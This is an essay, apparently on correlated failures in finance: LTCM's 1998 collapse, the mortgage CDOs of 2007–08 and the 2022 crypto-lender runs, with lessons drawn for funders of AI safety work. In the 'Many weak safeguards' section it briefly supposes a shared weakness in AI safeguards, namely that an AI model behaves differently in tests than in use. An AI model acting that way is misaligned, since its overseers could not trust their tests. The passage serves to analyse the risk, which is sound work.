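That drop hurts the traders twice. For every dollar the price falls, they lose one dollar on each of the x₀ shares they held before the shock. Lenders may also raise the margin by some amount m′, which the traders must find for each of the x₁ shares they hold now. The first dollar of losses therefore leaves them short by a further

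r = (x₀ + m′x₁) / (Dm)

dollars, which forces another round of sales. The rounds add up to 1 + r + r² + …, so if r is below 1, the price falls 1/(1 − r) times as far as it did in the first round.

The two effects do more damage together than separately. If losses on existing shares alone, or rising margins alone, made r 0.4, the price would fall 1.67 times as far as in the first round. If both contributed 0.4, r would be 0.8 and the price would fall five times as far.

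The price can also jump. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical examples, a share is worth 120 and the traders have 900 of capital. The market can settle at 120, but also at about 94, where higher margins stop the traders from buying enough to lift the price. If the traders lose 150 of their capital, the market can no longer settle at 120, only at a low price. The model explains how a modest loss, such as the one Russia caused, could have a large effect on world markets.

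Rising margins can force very large sales. LTCM had estimated that in a severe crisis, the margin on the safest commercial-mortgage securities might rise from 2% to 10%. With $2 of capital, a fund could hold $100 of these securities before the rise and only $20 after it. LTCM had therefore arranged fixed margins for several weeks on many of its loans. But other firms with similar strategies faced higher margins, and their selling could hurt LTCM regardless of its own loan terms.

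The model also explains why unrelated assets move together. Let φ be the value to a trader of one extra dollar of capital. When capital is plentiful, φ is 1, since the dollar is worth only itself. When capital is scarce, the trader could use it to buy something cheap, so φ is higher. Traders put their money wherever it earns most per dollar of margin, until every asset they trade offers the same return. Each asset's price then differs from its true value by

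m(φ − 1).

φ is a common factor across assets. While capital is plentiful, it stays at 1 and has no effect on prices, so an analyst with only calm-period data couldn't detect it. If it rises to 1.1, an asset with a $20 margin is mispriced by $2 and one with a $50 margin by $5, however little the two assets have in common.

Margins rise in a crisis when lenders can't tell whether prices are falling because of panic or bad news, and treat every large price movement as a sign of danger. A lender who knows that a price has fallen only because of panic should accept a lower margin, since the price will probably recover.

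### Copied trades or a flight to safety?

Edwards explains the crisis by a general flight to safety, without invoking copied trades. After Russia's default, investors everywhere sold risky, hard-to-trade assets and bought safe, easily traded ones. Emerging-market governments and companies paid about 6 percentage points more interest than the US government in July 1998, and 17 points more by 10 September. LTCM had mostly bought the riskier or less easily traded asset in each pair and sold the safer one, so a general flight to safety would have hurt nearly all its trades at once.

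MacKenzie accepts that this flight happened but argues that selling of copied trades added to it. The two explanations predict the same price movements for most positions. Their predictions differ where LTCM had bet on some prices but not on similar ones, and where it held the safer asset in a pair.

One such case involves swaps, contracts in which one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other a variable one. The *swap spread* is the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield of a similar government bond. Fear of bank failures should widen the spread in every country. In America and Britain, LTCM had bet that it would narrow, so firms abandoning the same bet would widen it further. In France, LTCM had bet that it would widen, so firms abandoning that bet would narrow it. In Japan, LTCM's bets cancelled out. MacKenzie compares average spreads in June and July 1998 with those in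 September, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | June–July | September | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |

The contrast is smaller in percentage terms because the French spread started so low. It rose by 35%, compared with 56% in America and 77% in Britain. But the order still matches what MacKenzie's account predicts, and he knows of no reason why a flight to safety would have spared France and Japan.

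Options show a similar pattern. LTCM had sold five-year options on the main share indices of America, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, but not on Japan's Nikkei index. An option's price implies how volatile traders expect the index to be. This implied volatility rose by between 7.1 and 9.5 percentage points for those five indices, but by only 4.7 points for the Nikkei. MacKenzie found price data for nine of LTCM's 13 largest positions. All nine price movements were consistent with the sale of copied trades, and a flight to safety cannot explain five of them.

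These data come from JWM Partners, the fund that succeeded LTCM, and MacKenzie had to use LTCM's portfolio as a proxy for those of its imitators. More importantly, as he acknowledges, a run on LTCM would produce the same price movements as selling by imitators. The options data are especially ambiguous because banks were deliberately valuing options to the fund's disadvantage. So there is good evidence that prices moved according to what LTCM held, but weaker evidence of how much of this was due to copying.

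The months before the run provide a little evidence. Salomon's desk closed in July, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, before Meriwether's letter. The finance professor Philippe Jorion's 2002 article *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* casts doubt on how widely firms shared positions. It cites Berkowitz and O'Brien, who found that the daily trading revenues of six American commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. Nearly identical portfolios at those banks would probably have produced a higher correlation. But the six banks did not include the hedge funds and investment banks that MacKenzie's interviewees named as the main imitators, and an average over 27 months could hide a few weeks of much higher correlation.

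Jorion also shows that international bank capital rules, a suspected cause of forced selling, responded too slowly to matter. The rules required commercial banks to hold more capital when markets became more volatile, but the requirement depended on averages over many months. For a fixed holding of American shares, it peaked only at the end of November 1998, after the crisis. This does not rule out selling caused by banks' internal limits, nervous managers or withdrawals from hedge funds.

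MacKenzie's other test is the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when investors again fled to safety. By then, his interviewees guessed, other firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in trades like LTCM's as in 1998. JWM Partners held a smaller version of LTCM's portfolio and roughly broke even that September. No big hedge fund failed that autumn, and investors added money to hedge funds, whereas in 1998 they had withdrawn it.

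If fear alone had caused the losses of 1998, similar trades should have suffered in 2001. But JWM Partners also borrowed much less than LTCM had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer copied trades from that of less leverage. The two shocks also differed, and this is only one pair of events. The sudden losses of computer-driven share funds in August 2007 look more like those of 1998. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of one such strategy over those days with the path a model predicts when all holders sell at once.

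### Leverage and underestimated risk

With less leverage, LTCM could have waited for its trades to recover, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets treated excessive leverage as the main policy problem. But leverage alone does not explain why LTCM failed and others didn't. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, calculated LTCM's leverage at 28 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 at Goldman Sachs, 30 at Merrill Lynch, 28 at Lehman Brothers and 22 at Morgan Stanley. The same ratio was less dangerous for the securities firms because they held less volatile assets and had more sources of income.

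The Working Group also noted that LTCM was diversified across markets but "not very well diversified as to strategy". In nearly every market, it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. An altruistic donor could make the same mistake by funding similar projects in ten countries.

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concludes that LTCM severely underestimated its risk because it relied on recent history and concentrated its bets. It also used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Some trades look safe only because nothing went wrong in the few years of data available. A fund that searches for the safest-looking trades will pick many of these, so it will underestimate its own risk even if its estimates are right on average across all trades. Donors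 who choose projects because they seem uncorrelated face the same bias.

These explanations are compatible. LTCM could have survived misjudging its correlations if it had borrowed less. With the same borrowing, it might have survived Russia's default if fewer firms had needed to sell the same assets. The partners had calculated the effects of a stock-market crash, an Italian default and a failure of European monetary union. They also knew that other arbitrageurs' trades would create some correlation, but they expected those firms to buy in a crisis.

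### What altruistic projects lack

Losses can spread between firms as they did in 1998 only if the firms hold the same assets, depend on money that others can withdraw at short notice, and trade in a market where one firm's sales lower prices and so cause losses for the rest.

AI safety projects overlap, since many share funders, staff and assumptions about AI, but they have no market price. If two groups study the same question and one closes, the other's work does not lose value. The remaining group may even find it easier to hire researchers and raise money. Copying another group's project may be wasteful, but it doesn't expose the copier to forced selling the way copying LTCM's trades did.

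These projects also usually run on grants, not loans. LTCM would have lost all its capital if its assets had fallen by 4%, but a research group whose income falls by 4% only has to cut its spending by 4%. It has no lender who can demand more collateral when a similar group has a bad month. A donor may have debts and volatile shares, but the donor bears the risk of that borrowing, and the project faces only an ordinary loss of income.

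Altruistic projects can also lose their funding suddenly, since many donors could decline to renew grants at the same time. But donors have less reason to race each other than LTCM's banks did. A bank that collected collateral early got money that might have been gone a week later, while a donor who leaves early may avoid some embarrassment but gets no larger share of anything. However, the banks rescued LTCM because its default would have cost them billions, and a failing research group has no creditors with that much to lose.

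The lack of prices also makes mistakes harder to notice. LTCM's managers could see the danger in the fund's daily valuations well before the capital was gone, and they had several weeks to look for new money. A group of AI safety projects built on the same mistake could carry on for years without a falling price to alert their funders.

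## Underestimated joint defaults in mortgage securities, 2007–2008

A poor estimate of correlation had made LTCM, a risky fund, look safer than it was. Banks in the American mortgage market used such estimates to combine risky home loans into securities that looked safe. Rating agencies, firms that grade debts by how likely borrowers are to repay, gave most of these securities their top grade, AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that in 2007 and 2008 the agency Moody's downgraded 36,346 securities built from pools of loans. Nearly a third of the downgraded securities had been AAA, and home loans backed 64% of them.

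### Pooling and tranching

A bank can pool its loans and sell shares in the pool. If the shares are equal, each has the same expected loss as the average loan. *Tranching* instead divides the pool into claims, or tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. The junior claim takes the first losses, and the senior claim loses nothing until the claims below it are worthless.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, while the senior claim pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of failing. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, so the senior claim is no safer than a single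 bond.

In general, if each bond defaults with probability p and the defaults have correlation ρ, both default with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The senior claim's risk here is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles it, from 1% to 1.9%. The junior claim's risk falls by the same amount, from 19% to 18.1%. Tranching moves risk from one investor to another without removing any from the pool, and the correlation determines how much reaches the senior claim.

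If three bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and the senior claim on the pool fails only when all three default, that claim has a 0.1% chance of failing if defaults are independent and a 10% chance if they are perfectly correlated. A larger pool can make the senior claim look safer, but it also makes an error in the correlation matter more.

Banks can also repeat the process. Suppose they pool two junior claims from separate pairs of bonds, each claim with a 19% chance of failing, and divide the new pool in the same way. If all the defaults are independent, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, so it is safer than the original bonds even though it is made from claims that were riskier than those bonds.

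### The Gaussian copula

An analyst can use a single correlation to work out how often two bonds will both default, but for thousands of loans, the analyst needs the probability of every possible number of defaults. The rating agencies estimated these probabilities with versions of the *Gaussian copula*, a model that links the loans through hidden scores.

Each loan gets a random score from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and defaults if the score falls below a threshold. For a loan with a 5% chance of default, the threshold is the value that 5% of scores fall below. In the simplest version, each score combines a common factor F, such as the state of the economy, with the loan's own remainder e:

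score = aF + √(1 − a²)e.

The weight a measures how much the loan depends on the economy, and any two loans' scores have a correlation of a². An analyst can therefore choose the loans' default probabilities separately from their correlation. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) describes a fuller version, which links the times at which borrowers default, and notes that analysts often used the same correlation for every pair of borrowers.

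The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence because the scores follow a normal distribution. If two scores have a correlation of ρ and one is t standard deviations below average, the other is on average only ρt below. To be equally extreme, it must fall a further (1 − ρ)t. This becomes less likely as t increases, because the distance grows while the spread of the second score around its expected value stays the same.

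Malevergne and Sornette warned of this danger well before the crisis in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*. Most pairs of currencies and large shares they tested were compatible with a Gaussian copula, but they could not rule out a copula with tail dependence. They calculated that an analyst who chose the Gaussian copula could miss up to three in five simultaneous extreme events.

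### How small errors changed the ratings

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, using a simplified version of the agencies' model. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. The correlation between bonds was 0.20 within a pool and zero across pools. The junior claim on each pool took the first losses, up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle claim took the next 6%, and the senior claim took the rest. The senior claim would therefore lose money only if more than 24 of the 100 bonds defaulted, and the expected number of defaults was five.

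The senior claim, which made up 88% of each pool, earned a AAA rating. The middle claim earned BBB−, the lowest of the ten "investment grade" ratings that many funds must limit themselves to. Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 middle claims and divided that pool in the same way. This time both the middle and senior claims earned AAA, so 94% of a pool made entirely of BBB− claims had the highest rating.

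They then changed the assumptions, one at a time, and rated the same claims again.

| Changed assumption | First-round senior claim | Second-round middle claim | Second-round senior claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5%, not 5% | AAA | BBB− | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | A+ | Too low to rate | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | BBB− | Too low to rate | B− |
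| Correlation 0.40, not 0.20 | A+ | B+ | AAA |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB− | C | AAA |
| Correlation 0.80 | BB | CC | AA+ |

When the default probability doubled to 10%, the expected payoff of the first-round senior claim fell by only 0.01%. It still lost its AAA rating because the investment grades span a narrow range of default rates, from 0.02% to 0.75% a year. But the same error in the default probability halved the expected payoff of the second-round middle claim.

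The correlations in this simulation are also lower than their labels suggest. The published default rates fit a model in which 0.20 is a, the weight on the common factor, but not one in which 0.20 is the correlation between defaults or between scores. With a weight of 0.20, two scores have a correlation of 0.04 and two defaults have a correlation of about 0.01. With a weight of 0.40, the default correlation is about 0.04. If the simulation used that model, the first-round senior claim loses its AAA rating when the default correlation rises from about 0.01 to 0.04, a change no analyst could reliably detect in a few years of data.

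An error in the estimated default rate grows when claims on mortgages are pooled again, even if all defaults are independent. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* works through an example from a book by Robert Pozen. A hundred mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, and one claim on them fails if ten or more default, which has a probability of 2.8%. A bank pools a hundred such claims from separate pools and sells a new claim that fails if ten or more of them fail, which has a probability of 0.05%. If the true default rate is 6%, the first claim's chance of failing rises to 7.75% and the new claim's to 24.7%. The new claim's risk rises so much because the expected number of failures in the second pool goes from about three to nearly eight, close to the ten that would make it fail.

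Coval and colleagues assumed zero correlation between pools throughout. This understated the risk of the second-round claims, because in the real market the same fall in house prices could damage every pool at once.

### What the mortgages had in common

The real second-round securities were *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs, built from claims on pools of mortgages. (Some CDOs were built from company debt, but most of the catastrophic losses were on the mortgage kind.) According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the report by the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), banks had trouble selling BBB claims on mortgage pools, so they built CDOs to buy them. One banker told a conference, "So we created the investor." Banks argued, and the rating agencies agreed, that if one BBB claim failed, a second was unlikely to fail at the same time.

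On average, mortgages backed 70% of the securities in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, and another 19% were claims on other CDOs backed by housing. The mortgages came from many parts of the country, and America had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression. But about three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, when lenders were asking for little proof of income. Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

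Combining loans from different regions made each pool safer, but it also made the pools more alike. To see why, suppose that any two loans in the country have a correlation of ρ, whether or not they are in the same pool. The average results of two pools then have a covariance of ρσ², and the variance of each pool is given by the portfolio formula. The correlation between two pools of n loans is therefore

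ρ / [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If the correlation between any two loans, ρ, is only 0.05, two pools of 100 loans have a correlation of 0.84, and two pools of 1,000 have a correlation of 0.98. The borrowers' individual misfortunes average out within each pool, leaving little except the risk they share, which combining the pools can't remove.

MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, found that the rating agencies counted the benefits of diversification twice. One department rated the mortgage securities and gave credit for the variety of loans. Another took those ratings, treated the securities much like company bonds, and gave credit for diversification again. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar one. This looked cautious, since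 the average correlation between losses on pairs of mortgage pools was only 0.06 from 1995 to 2002. LTCM's partners had made almost the same adjustment, raising their correlation from 0.1 to 0.3.

Around 2006, a few specialists at one rating agency simulated defaults on the underlying mortgages and used the results to calculate a correlation of about 0.8 between the securities. They never wrote up the work because they were not responsible for rating these CDOs and thought their method was crude. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made the CDOs built from BBB claims unprofitable to create.

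The agencies' models also shared a weakness in how they treated house prices. Coval and colleagues report that, on a conference call with an investment firm in March 2007, the agency Fitch said its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If they fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AAA claims. Many buyers relied on the agencies' ratings and had no model of their own.

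### How the losses spread

After house prices began to fall in 2006, the second-round claims fared much worse than the first-round ones. By August 2008, an index of BBB claims on subprime mortgages from early 2007 had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. Most AAA claims on such pools had avoided default when MacKenzie wrote, though many had lost their rating. But the CDOs made mainly from BBB claims failed in large numbers. Over 80% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 went into formal default, compared with about 30% of those from 2005.

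Banks had kept many of the senior claims, partly because regulators required only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. By autumn 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $21.9 billion. The insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other investors' losses, wrote off $33.2 billion. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses on these CDOs at $290 billion.

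The investment bank Lehman Brothers had written off only $200 million on mortgage CDOs by June 2008, but had lost billions on other holdings, and it went bankrupt on 15 September. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that savers used almost like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. The day after the bankruptcy, the fund announced that its shares, which it had aimed to keep at a dollar, were worth 97 cents. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, including many that had lent nothing to Lehman, until the US Treasury offered a guarantee. Falling house prices had been a common factor in the mortgage defaults, but the run spread the losses to funds that had made no bet on housing.

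### How far was the model to blame?

The magazine article *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009) blamed the crisis on financial modeller David Li's version of the Gaussian copula. Others still blame the model. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) criticises its lack of tail dependence, but wrongly describes this as an assumption that two mortgage defaults would be uncorrelated. The model allows any correlation the analyst chooses. Setting the correlation between mortgage securities to 0.8 would have made most of the deals impossible, even without tail dependence.

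MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, argue that bankers did not trust Li's model blindly. Of the five modellers who gave them an opinion of it before the crisis, four were critical, and even the fifth admitted that it understated extreme events. Banks kept using it because their accountants and competitors did. Their trading desks lost perhaps a billion dollars in some cases on CDOs built from company debt, too little to destroy a global bank. The ratings of mortgage CDOs led to the ruinous losses, and the agencies mostly produced those ratings with simpler models than Li's.

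The agencies also had a procedure that worked better, which they used to rate CDOs made from claims on other *company-debt* CDOs. They merged all the underlying debts and applied the model once, so they counted diversification only once and caught companies that appeared in several pools. Such deals were less profitable, and the market for them stayed small. So the same family of models did much less harm when analysts applied it to the original debts.

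Incentives made the agencies' errors worse, because banks chose which agencies would rate their securities and paid them for it. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies doubled their revenue to over $6 billion a year between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex securities. An analyst at one agency wrote in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as expected if banks shopped for the most generous agency. But over 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the failure.

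Some banks exploited the models deliberately. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used software to search for the highest-yielding securities that would still produce enough AAA claims. The highest yields usually came from the securities that other investors considered riskiest, so the search favoured assets whose danger the model missed. LTCM had unintentionally done something similar when it picked trades that looked safe in a few years of data.

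The FCIC called the collapse of the housing bubble the "spark", and blamed low interest rates, easy credit, weak regulation and "toxic mortgages" for inflating it. Four members dissented from its report (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Bad lending explains why so many borrowers defaulted, but the double counting of diversification better explains why so much of the loss fell on investors who thought they had bought the safest claims. By underestimating joint defaults, the rating agencies also encouraged more bad lending, which helped make such defaults more common. Investors who bought BBB claims used to inspect the loans carefully, but the CDOs outbid them, and the CDOs' managers mostly relied on ratings.

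### Many weak safeguards

A AAA company bond is safe because the company is very likely to be able to pay, whereas a AAA claim on a pool of subprime loans is safe only if the loans don't default together. When safety comes only from combining risky parts, it is no more reliable than the estimate of how often those parts will fail together, and better data on each part can't make up for a bad estimate of the risks they share.

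The same is true of a claim that many weak AI safety efforts add up to strong protection. Suppose five safeguards would each fail to stop a disaster 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But an analyst might be only 90% sure that they are independent, and think there is a 10% chance that they share a weakness that would make them all fail together 20% of the time. The probability that all five fail is then 0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1 in 50. With ten safeguards, the probability that all of them fail would still be about 1 in 50.

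This calculation treats the correlation itself as uncertain and averages over its possible values, as Coval and colleagues recommend for credit ratings. The result depends almost entirely on the pessimistic case. To claim that all five safeguards would fail together less than once in a thousand, the analyst would have to be more than 99.6% sure that they share no such weakness. Testing each safeguard separately, however thoroughly, could not justify that confidence. The analyst would need to test them together, or find out whether they rely on the same assumption, such as that an AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

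Weak safeguards are still useful. Even in the pessimistic case, the five together stop 80% of disasters. When the benefits of projects simply add up, as when several groups each train researchers, correlation doesn't change the expected total, just as it doesn't change the expected payoff of a whole loan pool. It does change the probability that at least one effort, or enough of them, will work.

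Donors can also count diversification twice, by treating a split among several grantmakers, each of which supports a hundred projects, as two layers of protection. Two such portfolios, like two mortgage pools, can be highly correlated even if any two projects are almost unrelated. To find out how much protection a second grantmaker adds, the donor would have to check what the projects in each portfolio depend on, which the rating agencies failed to do with mortgages.

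## Unpaid debts and withdrawals in the crypto crash of 2022

Customers of crypto lenders had no way to find out where their money had gone, whereas the rating agencies could have looked up which mortgages lay behind each security. Celsius, Voyager, BlockFi and Genesis took deposits of bitcoin and other digital tokens, paid interest on them and promised that customers could withdraw at short notice. In August 2021 they offered at least 7% a year on tokens tied to the dollar, when most bank accounts paid almost nothing. To earn that interest, they lent out the deposits, partly to the same hedge fund.

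All four, along with the exchange FTX, went bankrupt between July 2022 and January 2023. Prices were falling across the crypto market, firms failed to repay each other, and customers who saw one platform fail withdrew their money from similar ones. Bankrupt American companies must list the payments they made in the 90 days before filing. *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023), published by the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, uses these lists to measure the withdrawals.

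### TerraUSD and Luna in May

TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth $1. Instead of backing it with dollars, its issuer, Terraform Labs, let holders swap one UST for $1 worth of newly created Luna, a second token whose price moved freely. If UST fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for $1 of Luna and sell the Luna. These trades reduced the supply of UST and pushed its price back up.

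The swap worked only while Luna's total market value, L, was large enough compared with the value of all UST, U. If every UST holder swapped and traders still valued all Luna together at L, the new Luna would account for U of that value, so the price of each Luna would fall by the fraction U/L. On 7 May 2022 there were about 18.5 billion UST, and Luna's total value was only about $4 billion more than UST's. A complete swap would have cut Luna's price by about 80%.

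In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar traced the collapse through Terra's public transaction records. Most UST was in Anchor, a lending service that paid depositors 19.5% a year. Borrowers paid far too little interest to cover this, and by April the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day. On 7 May two accounts withdrew between 375 and 400 million UST from Anchor, and other large holders followed. Terraform Labs and an allied foundation spent about $2.5 billion defending UST's price. Late on 9 May the total value of Luna fell to that of UST, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May UST was below 20 cents and Luna was practically worthless.

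UST had also lost its peg in May 2021 and recovered. Most traders did not know that Terraform Labs had propped it up, and they took the recovery as a sign of stability. In 2022 the accounts that had been on Terra longest lost more than newer ones of similar size and sophistication.

### Three Arrows, Celsius and Voyager in the summer

Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, had more than $200 million in Luna, according to the law firm Mintz (2022). It had also borrowed about $2.4 billion from Genesis, $1 billion from BlockFi, $680 million from Voyager and $75 million from Celsius. It could not repay these loans, and its liquidation began in the British Virgin Islands on 27 June. Voyager had lent the fund $350 million in a dollar stablecoin and 15,250 bitcoin without collateral, after what the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), called "grossly inadequate due diligence".

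Celsius failed mainly for reasons other than its losses on UST. Pillay (2023), whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, found that Celsius had promised customers $1.36 billion more in interest than it earned from their deposits. It had also spent at least $558 million buying its own token, CEL, largely to push up the price. When UST began to fall, Celsius got out of it within three days and lost only $30 million, but by then its capital was already "near zero".

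Celsius's own customers also withdrew money, taking out 20% of their funds between 9 and 20 May and 10% of the rest between 9 and 12 June. Celsius stopped withdrawals on 12 June and filed for bankruptcy a month later.

The run on Voyager began the day Celsius stopped paying. By 2 July, Voyager's customers had withdrawn 39% of their funds. Voyager had lent Three Arrows the equivalent of about a fifth of what it owed customers before the run, so it could hardly have survived the default even if customers had stayed. It filed for bankruptcy on 5 July. *Declaration of Stephen Ehrlich, Chief Executive Officer of the Debtors* (Ehrlich, 2022) described Voyager as a viable business facing a short-term "run on the bank". In a later complaint, the CFTC blamed Voyager's own "reckless transfers".

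### Alameda, FTX and BlockFi in November

During the summer, FTX appeared to be rescuing other crypto firms. It invested in BlockFi and acquired the right to buy it. Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had co-founded, gave Voyager a credit line. Blockworks' *Voyager Files for Bankruptcy Days After Freezing Withdrawals* lists Alameda as Voyager's largest creditor, with $75 million in unsecured loans. But Alameda had apparently also borrowed from Voyager, since the CFTC complaint includes the trading arm of a bankrupt exchange among Voyager's borrowers, a description that fits Alameda.

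A fall in crypto prices should not bankrupt an honest exchange. If it owes customers ten bitcoin and holds ten bitcoin, it can pay them at any price. FTX could not pay its customers because it had let Alameda use their money. *FTX Collapse* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failure to this diversion of funds, to leverage and to FTT, a token FTX had issued. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

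FTT made loans look safer than they were. Suppose an exchange lends $8 of its customers' money to a trading firm, which pledges $12 of the exchange's own token as collateral. On paper, the token could lose a third of its value and still cover the loan. But people hold the token because they expect the exchange to do well. If customers doubt the exchange and ask for their $8, the token may fall to $1 the same day, leaving the exchange $7 short.

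Pillay found that Celsius had accepted FTT as collateral from FTX in 2021, although Celsius knew that the token's price depended largely on FTX. Other lenders refused to take CEL from Celsius because its price depended largely on Celsius.

FTX's customers withdrew 37% of their funds between 6 and 11 November, almost all of it within two days. Bankman-Fried said that FTX had held enough liquid funds to cover 24 days of average withdrawals, but that this met only 80% of the demand on the worst day. His figures imply that demand that day was 30 times the average. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. BlockFi, which had paid out billions earlier in the year, stopped withdrawals the same day, and Genesis stopped them five days later.

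The table gives the Chicago Fed's figures for all five platforms.

| Platform | Lent to Three Arrows | Share of customer funds withdrawn | Stopped withdrawals | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | $75 million | 20% (9–20 May), 10% (9–12 June) | 12 June | 13 July |
| Voyager | About $680 million | 14% (9–20 May), 39% (12 June–2 July) | 1 July | 5 July |
| FTX | No figure | 37% (6–11 November) | 8–11 November | 11 November |
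| BlockFi | $1 billion | 12% (9–16 November) | 11 November | 28 November |
| Genesis | $2.4 billion | 21% (7–15 November) | 16 November | 19 January 2023 |

*ASRI* (2026), a proposed index of crypto risk, cites work by Vidal-Tomás and colleagues that traces FTX's fall to Terra. They argue that Terra's collapse caused a liquidity shortage, which exposed FTX's dependence on FTT and its opaque dealings with Alameda. So the crash in prices was bad luck for anyone who relied on FTX, including the groups that the Future Fund supported, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. The exchange, the trading firm and the founder's donations had looked separate, but they all depended on the same token and the same customers' money.

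### Who left first

Large investors usually withdrew their money before small ones. On Terra, Liu and colleagues found that accounts with more than 10 million UST in Anchor had withdrawn nearly everything by the end of 12 May. Accounts with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started almost two days later and still had about half their money there. The smallest accounts, with less than 1,000 UST, on average kept adding money until 10 May. They lost 76% of the value of their Terra holdings, compared with 26% for the largest. Anyone could watch the withdrawals on the public record, but this mostly helped people who knew how to read it.

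At Celsius in June, customers with more than $500,000 withdrew up to 5% of their money a day, and those with less than $67,000 withdrew about 3%. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split among bitcoin holders, with the largest selling after both the Terra and FTX collapses while small holders bought.

When a platform can't repay everyone, customers who withdraw early gain at the expense of those who stay. Suppose a platform owes customers $100 and has $80. If it closed at once, everyone would get 80 cents on the dollar. If it first paid half its customers in full, the other half would share the remaining $30 and get 60 cents on the dollar. Even a customer who thinks the platform is probably sound therefore has a reason to withdraw before finding out.

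Celsius had an internal test of whether it could survive a 20% outflow combined with a steep fall in prices. When it failed the test in May, it switched to an easier one.

### Falling prices, bad debts and guilt by resemblance

All the platforms were exposed to falling prices. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, lost around 75% of their value, and Cornelli and colleagues put the market's total loss in 2022 at more than $1.8 trillion. Over $450 billion of this was lost after Terra's collapse and another $200 billion after FTX's. Stock markets did not fall noticeably more in countries where more people used crypto after either collapse, although crypto and technology shares both fell over the year.

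The firms' own sales caused some of the fall in prices. *Leverage Staking with Liquid Staking Derivatives (LSDs)* (2024) reports that stETH, a tradable claim on ether that its owners have locked up to help run the network, had traded close to one ether until Terra's collapse. Firms including Celsius then sold it heavily, and its price fell to 0.931 ether on 18 May. As with Long-Term Capital Management's trades, sales by firms that needed cash lowered the value of what others held.

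Unpaid debts mattered much more at some platforms than at others. Voyager had lent Three Arrows enough for the loss to ruin Voyager, while Celsius's loan to Three Arrows was only about 1% of what Celsius owed its customers. A list of who owed what to whom would have shown that Voyager was vulnerable, but not most of what was wrong with Celsius.

Customers can also start a run because one firm's failure is evidence about similar firms. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that crypto lenders as a group are reckless. Each lender has a 50% chance of failing this year if they are, and a 1% chance if they aren't. The customer's own lender then has a 5.9% chance of failing. If a different lender fails, the group is probably reckless, and the chance that the customer's own lender will fail rises to 43%, though nothing about that lender has changed. At 8% annual interest, withdrawing for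 a month costs less than 1% of the deposit, so it would be odd not to withdraw.

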